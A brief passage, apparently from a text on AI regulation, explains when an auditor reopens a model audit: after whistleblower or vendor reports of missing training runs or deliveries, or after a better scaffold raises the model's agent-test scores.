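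New evidence can also reopen an audit even if the weights haven't changed. A whistleblower may describe a run missing from the records, or a vendor may report a delivery missing from the inventory. The auditor should then return to the records, starting with the updates closest to the alleged date. If a better scaffold raises the model's score on agent tests, the auditor should repeat the tests, because the regulator granted the lighter rules when the model was a poor agent. The higher score does not cast doubt on the records in the way a missing run or delivery does.
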